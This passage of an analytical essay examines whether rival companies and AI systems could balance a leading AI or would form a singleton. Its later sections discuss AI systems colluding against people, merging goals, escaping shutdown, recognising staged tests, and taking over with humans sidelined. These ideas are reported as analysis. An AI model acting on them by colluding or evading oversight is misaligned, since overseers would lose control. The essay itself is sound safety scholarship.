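Other countries may be alarmed if the talks go well. Rachman notes that people called the Shenzhen summit, which Russia's president also attended, "Yalta 2.0", after the 1945 conference at which three leaders settled much of Europe's future without consulting most Europeans. If the United States and China agreed to run the most advanced AI jointly and keep it from everyone else, the result could be a singleton with two members, and the balance of power between them would not protect other countries. Nothing agreed in Shenzhen came close to that, and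 the presidents were still arguing over chips.

### How companies treat the one in front

Companies try to beat each other all the time, so ordinary competition can look like balancing. An act is more likely to be balancing if it weakens the leader more than it helps the company that does it.

Giving away a model is the best example of how a rival can weaken the leader. Suppose a customer would pay up to $100 for the leader's AI if it had no alternative. If another company releases a free model that does four-fifths of what the customer needs, the leader can charge only about $20, which leaves it less money for research. The Chinese company DeepSeek had this kind of effect when it released its R1 model in January 2025, and American technology shares fell sharply. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained in 2024 that publishing the Llama models cost Meta less than it would cost a company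 whose business was selling access to models.

The companies that benefit from an open release don't have to agree on it, but it undercuts other laggards that hoped to sell their models. It also works only against a leader that needs customers. A government project, or a company that used its best AI mainly to build better AI, would lose little income if a weaker model were free. Open releases can also serve companies near the front, such as OpenAI, which published open-weight models in August 2025.

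Formal alliances among lagging companies have been looser. In December 2023, Meta and IBM founded the AI Alliance with more than fifty other companies, universities and research bodies to promote open development. Its members shared tools and research but did not pool their chips to train a model that could overtake the leaders. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy a very large quantity of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, and received the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares. The deal gave AMD a strong reason to help OpenAI, and OpenAI a second supplier. OpenAI had announced an even larger partnership with Nvidia two weeks earlier, so it was hedging against Nvidia's dominance rather than turning against the company.

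A company that falls behind may also buy from a leader. Apple announced in January 2026 that it would base its next AI models on Google's Gemini after struggling to build good enough ones itself. The deal gave Apple a better product and Google a very large customer. This is bandwagoning, but Apple has a contract that courts would enforce, and a dominant state's followers would not.

Large customers tend to use more than one AI supplier. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Weeks later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, whose models it had already added to its office software. Buyers who split their orders keep the second and third suppliers in business, which makes it harder for the leader to drive them out. They do this to get better prices and avoid relying on one company, so the effect on the balance of power is a by-product. That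 effect would weaken if one model became so much better that companies buying any other fell behind their competitors.

Antitrust law lets companies appeal to an authority stronger than the leader, an option states do not have. In September 2025 an American judge, Amit Mehta, banned Google from making exclusive contracts for search or its Gemini app, after the company lost a case about its monopoly in internet search. He also ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors, which may include AI companies. The case was about search and did not treat Google as the leader in AI. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that their partnership shut out competing chatbots. xAI was using the law against a company that was ahead of it, although Musk's long personal quarrel with OpenAI makes the motive less clear.

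But the courts are slow. The US government filed the Google case in October 2020, almost five years before Mehta's ruling on remedies. An AI company in a fast takeoff could go from a small lead to an overwhelming one in less time than it takes to prepare a trial. Antitrust law can also obstruct a coalition, because competitors that agree to divide markets or hold back their products could be breaking it themselves.

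OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a plan to bandwagon. The company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if it shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI expected to work out the details case by case, and suggested as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. It wanted to avoid a race that left no time to be careful.

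If OpenAI changed sides, the effect on the balance of power would be large. Suppose the leader has 40 units of strength, OpenAI has 30 and the other companies have 30 between them. Before OpenAI changes sides, the leader faces rivals with 60 units. Afterwards, the leader's side has 70 and the remaining rivals have 30. The promise would take effect when the leader was close to its goal, which is when a balancing coalition would most need its strongest member.

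OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with another project that is close to AGI may never take effect. OpenAI would decide for itself whether the project shared its values and was likely to succeed, and a company that believes it can still win has a strong reason to answer no. Other companies repeatedly overtook OpenAI during 2025 and 2026, and it kept competing.

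## Whether AI systems would check one another

Governments and courts may be too slow to restrain an AI leader that improves within months, but other AI systems could react as fast as the leader. If several advanced systems pursued different goals, one that tried to take over would threaten the goals of all the rest, and they might combine against it. However, such a balance might not protect people, and if the AI systems that beat the leader then stayed together, they would themselves be a singleton.

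### An alliance of AI systems against a power-seeker

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes that AI systems with different aims band together, with human help, to stop any one of them from seizing too much control. He calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a body of people who give up some power in return for protection. His model is what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which a group combines against a would-be tyrant. Human groups have often done this, whereas the strongest male dominates a group of capuchin monkeys. Weapons helped people do so, because a weak person with a pistol can defeat a strong one.

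The comparison is weak in one respect, because a human tyrant must recruit followers, which warns others, whereas an AI system could copy itself instead.

Hendrycks concedes that the alliance would be useless against a system more powerful than the rest combined, and less effective whenever power is very concentrated. Whether the others can match the leader depends on how quickly strength falls off below it. Suppose the second, third and fourth systems have a half, a third and a quarter of the leader's strength. Together they have 108% of it, which is just enough. If they instead have a quarter, a ninth and a sixteenth, and the pattern continues, no number of followers is enough, because even infinitely many would total only about 64% of the leader's strength. The alliance may also lack an equivalent of the pistol, since a robust AI system could be very hard to destroy.

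### Keeping AI systems from acting as a bloc

Eric Drexler, the engineer whose work on nanotechnology Bostrom cited, wants AI systems to check each other without forming an alliance. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he rejects the idea that "the AIs" would face humanity as one side. He would divide a large task among many systems. Some would propose plans, others would look for flaws in those plans and advise the people choosing between them, specialised agents would carry out the steps, and monitors would report the results to people.

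Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table applies them to the AI systems of rival companies or countries, a case he does not discuss.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Rival developers' systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many | A few leading models, each with many copies |
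| Defectors | Collusion works without everyone | One defector ruins it | A few strong systems might be enough |
| Histories and objectives | They are similar | They differ or conflict | Similar training, competing owners |
| Communication | Any two systems can talk freely | Information flows through few channels | Hard to limit once systems can use the internet |
| Decisions | They are repeated, and others can see them | Each is made once, and others see little | Repeated and partly visible |
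| Knowledge of these conditions | All the systems share it | They do not share it | Capable systems would probably share it |

A single laboratory could arrange most of the conditions in the third column for its own systems, and Drexler points out that it would often have practical reasons to do so. For example, using several critics improves the answers, and limiting communication prevents unwanted dependencies. Nobody can arrange these conditions for all the world's AI systems. Separate owners would help in one respect, since each company would gain by exposing a competitor's model.

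The two proposals also require opposite conditions. To unite against a power-seeker, AI systems need to communicate, deal with each other repeatedly and know what the others know. Drexler would remove these conditions. His systems would work more like auditors, any one of which could expose a dangerous plan to people who would then stop it. That may prevent a leader from emerging inside a well-run laboratory, but it does little about a leader that people can no longer stop.

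### Whether they would settle with one another

Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced systems to cooperate whenever they all gain by it, even if their goals are unrelated and no matter what people have done to keep them apart. Suppose two such systems each value control of the world's resources at 1 and shutdown at 0. If they police each other until people shut both down, each gets 0. If they take control from people and draw lots for the resources, each can expect 0.5.

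People could also ally with one system by promising it a guaranteed 60% of the resources for helping to defeat the other, which is better than a 50% chance of everything. Some of Yudkowsky's critics see no reason to expect two AI systems to unite against people more readily than people and one system would unite against the other. Yudkowsky answers that people would make poor partners. Advanced systems might predict each other by modelling each other's reasoning, while people could not predict the systems well enough to make a reliable bargain. If people could, he adds, they could bargain safely with one system and would not need several to balance one another.

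A conspiracy must also stay secret. If each of five systems has an independent 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is 77%. With twenty systems, it falls to 36%. Drexler similarly argues, in reply to his critics, that collusion is fragile under conditions that developers would find natural to set up. The risk of exposure is a much weaker safeguard if the systems can act before anyone believes the informer.

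Yudkowsky accepts that less capable systems might fail to cooperate, but asks what people could do with them before somebody built stronger ones, perhaps six months later. Drexler would use them to find weaknesses and plan defences, then build them while defenders still had far more resources than any attacker. So the two disagree partly about whether there would be enough time. Software repairs might be ready within six months, but new factories or a worldwide system for detecting diseases probably would not be.

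### Why a balance among AI systems might not protect people

Between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain too much on the other two. The balance between the three survived, but Poland ceased to exist as a state.

People could end up like Poland, which stronger neighbours divided among themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that negotiation depends on a balance of power. Two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other. An AI system bent on preserving itself might make a similar deal with people, but would have reason to keep it only until it could win without them. The paper adds that a predator would starve if it wiped out its prey, while an invasive species can easily displace a native one that lives in the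 same way. It suggests that the second comparison may fit AI better, because developers design AI to do human work.

In Niou and Ordeshook's model, an actor survives only if it can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose three AI systems have 40, 35 and 20 units of strength and people have 5. Any two systems have a majority without people, and no single system has one with them, so people are not essential to any coalition. If the systems have 48, 30 and 17 instead, the 5 human units decide whether the strongest can overpower the other two. People would then be safe for as long as the strongest system and the other two combined stayed that evenly matched.

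People would have more to bargain with early on, because AI systems will need them to run power stations and chip factories until robots improve. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, suggests that strong agents leave weaker ones alone today because conquest uses up a lot of resources and because the most valuable thing to gain is often the other person, who would be worth much less enslaved. Neither reason would apply to an AI system with cheap weapons and capable robots.

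People might not be safe even if friendly AI systems fought on their side. The blogger xuenay (2016) doubted the idea of playing AI systems off against each other, because people might be caught in the crossfire. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a hostile system that releases a deadly virus. A friendly system might design a vaccine quickly, but testing and manufacturing it would still take months or years. The attacker could release another virus in the meantime, and most of the people the friendly system was defending could die before it won.

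Robin Hanson is more hopeful. He has compared living among far more capable robots to retiring abroad, where a newcomer with few useful skills mainly needs the inhabitants to respect property rights. If the laws that protect human property also keep the peace among AI systems, those systems would have their own reason to uphold them. Wei Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that systems able to merge their goals would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

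### When the winning coalition becomes the singleton

Human coalitions often break up after they win. In May 1913 the Ottoman Empire made peace after losing a war to Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro. A month later Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece over how to divide the territory they had won. The countries that defeated Hitler split into the opposing sides of the Cold War within a few years. These conflicts killed many people, but they also kept the winners from ruling everyone else together.

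The balancing objection depends on rivals trusting one another enough to defeat the leader but too little to stay united afterwards. AI systems that overcame the commitment problem, which makes states fear what a stronger partner will do later, might win and then stay united. Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to be a joint body, so a coalition that kept control and left no rival able to resist it would qualify. Rivals would then have united, as the objection predicts, but still formed a singleton.

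Winning AI systems would have reasons to stay united. *Superintelligence* considers how a singleton might form after a transition that left several powers. One of them might gain a decisive advantage from a second technological leap, or they might unite by treaty. A treaty would let them avoid wars and arms races and divide the resources of space without wasteful competition. Human governments could gain from a similar union but have never formed one, so the argument depends on what AI systems could do that governments cannot.

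### Whether goals can be merged

Dai answers that AI systems might become one agent by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores for how much each system values every outcome. Dai asserts in the post that this is likely but doesn't explain how the systems would do it.

Suppose system A has 60 units of strength, system B has 40, and they are competing for 100 units of resources. Each one's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined strength, and a war would destroy 20 units of the resources. On average, A would get 48 units by fighting and B would get 32. If they instead replace themselves with a joint successor that spends 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's, both do better, and neither original is left to break the agreement.

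Adding the two goals together would not produce this result, however. Suppose each system's success rises in direct proportion to the resources spent on its goal, and the successor maximises 0.6 times A's success plus 0.4 times B's. It would spend all 100 units on A's goal, because every unit counts for more there, so B would refuse. The two could instead design the successor to keep to a fixed division, or to draw lots once with a 60% chance for A. With diminishing returns, where each extra unit spent on a goal adds less than the last, the successor would also spend something on both goals.

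A harder problem is that today's AI systems have no written utility function to merge. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted, and nobody can tell from them what goal a system has. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, imagines systems becoming more alike by directly sharing weights and other internal information, much as bacteria swap genes. Developers can already average the weights of some models, but this generally works only if the models started from the same trained version. Averaging also combines whatever the weights contain, without showing either side what the merged model will try to do.

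Dai points out that AI systems that let people shut them down or change them probably couldn't merge with systems that don't, or with systems that answer to different people. If merging brought a large advantage, these controllable systems would fall behind those that could merge. Developers might then be tempted to weaken human control to stay competitive, and people would have little influence in the coalition that eventually won.

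### Whether systems could verify each other's commitments

Two AI systems might trust each other without merging if each could inspect the program that would carry out the other's promise. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could work in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier for an AI race, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Each side submits a program that can read the other's code. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Both sides then get 3. If one side submits a different program, the other's program defects and the first side gets at most 2, so neither gains by cheating.

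Requiring identical programs is very restrictive. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Christiano, Yudkowsky and four others, describes programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate with them. Two such programs can cooperate even if they are written differently.

These results apply to short programs in a simple game. The code of a large AI model is also fairly short, but reading it is little help in predicting the model's behaviour, which depends on the weights. Nobody can yet prove how such a model would act in a new situation. AI systems may become better than people at interpreting weights, which Bengio and colleagues list among the reasons superintelligent systems might cooperate more easily than people do.

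A system could also test a copy of its partner. If the copy kept its promises in 1,000 independent trials, the system could be 95% confident that its partner would break fewer than about 0.3% of promises in similar situations. But the test matters most for situations in which betrayal would actually succeed, and a capable partner might recognise that such a situation was staged. Hendrycks compares this problem to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only when it detected a test.

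Inspection is also hard in practice. Each side has to know that the program it examined is the one controlling the other's weapons, that no hidden copies exist elsewhere, and that later training will not change the program's behaviour. Special chips might let inspectors confirm which program those chips were running, but inspectors could not rule out other chips in a secret data centre. Handing over a working copy is also dangerous, because the recipient can search it for inputs that make it malfunction, so the systems that distrust each other most would have the strongest reasons to refuse inspection.

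AI systems might still learn far more about one another than governments can. The language models that made and broke alliances in games of Diplomacy had only each other's messages to rely on. But AI systems could be easier to trust than foreign governments and still be far from able to make a permanent commitment.

### What would make a member stay

If the members of a victorious coalition remain separate, each will compare its share with what it could take by force. Suppose four equally strong systems each receive a quarter of the world's resources, and one considers fighting the other three. Under the contest formula used earlier, its chance of winning is 25% if m, which measures how much an advantage in strength matters, is 1, and 10% if m is 2. Since a war would also destroy some of the resources, it does better to stay in the coalition.

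Now suppose it doubles its strength while the others' strength stays the same. Its chance rises to 40% if m is 1 and 31% if m is 2, so it may do better by fighting. For this reason, some of Yudkowsky's critics expect any coalition of AI systems with conflicting goals to last only until one member can overpower the rest. The coalition's breakup would prevent a joint singleton, but the member that overpowered the others could become a singleton by itself.

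The members could try to prevent this by adjusting shares whenever their relative strength changed, or by limiting each other's growth. Either would require constant inspection. They could also build a separate system to control all the weapons and enforce the agreement. If that system worked, no member could leave, and the enforcer would be the single decision-making agency at the top. A coalition whose members could still leave and defend themselves would not be a singleton, even if they cooperated well.

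Hoffman argues that several powers can turn into a singleton, but that a singleton, once established, is always stable because it can suppress any rival. If so, even a small yearly risk adds up. A 2% chance each year that the remaining systems unite permanently amounts to an 87% chance within a century. But the stability of singletons is an assumption, and it is less convincing for a union of systems with different goals than for a single agent. Such a union could break up over a question its founders had not foreseen.

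### Whether copies count as separate balancers

A world with millions of AI systems might contain very few independent ones. *AGIs as collectives* argues that developers will have strong incentives to copy a capable system many times and let the copies share what they learn, so it may be useful to think of the group as a single system. If 10,000 companies used copies of three models, a coalition against one of those models could have only two independent members.

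Copies could work together efficiently, but they would tend to make the same choice. The 36% chance that twenty systems would all keep a secret was calculated as if each decided independently. Twenty copies that always decided alike would keep it 95% of the time. If the power-seeking system was itself one of the copies, the others might join it, since they would have been trained towards the same goals. Cooperation among copies would therefore reveal little about whether rival developers' systems would unite. A single flaw could also let an attacker disable all the copies at once.

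Models from different developers are more independent, but they learn from much of the same text by similar methods. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. A model asked to check another's work would then be more likely to miss what the other had missed, though similar mistakes do not imply similar goals or a willingness to conspire. Distillation may add to the problem. A follower that trains its model on the leader's outputs to keep up could copy some of the leader's tendencies along with its abilities, which would make the follower's model less useful as a check.

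The number of independent systems could also fall over time. In human companies, the cost of coordinating staff rises faster than the number of staff, which limits how large a company can usefully grow. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that copies of one AI system would largely escape this limit and could profitably take over much bigger parts of the economy than any company owns now. The copies would not need to merge utility functions if they all served the same person. Beren (2026) speculates that easy communication between AI systems could eventually lead to a "supermind" and perhaps a singleton.

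Competition law could keep several AI developers in business, as it has in other industries. National rivalry may preserve more independent AI systems than the market would, because governments are unlikely to run their armies on a rival country's model. Governments would control those systems, at least at first, so whether the systems opposed a leader would depend on the same kinds of human decisions that have delayed or divided earlier coalitions.
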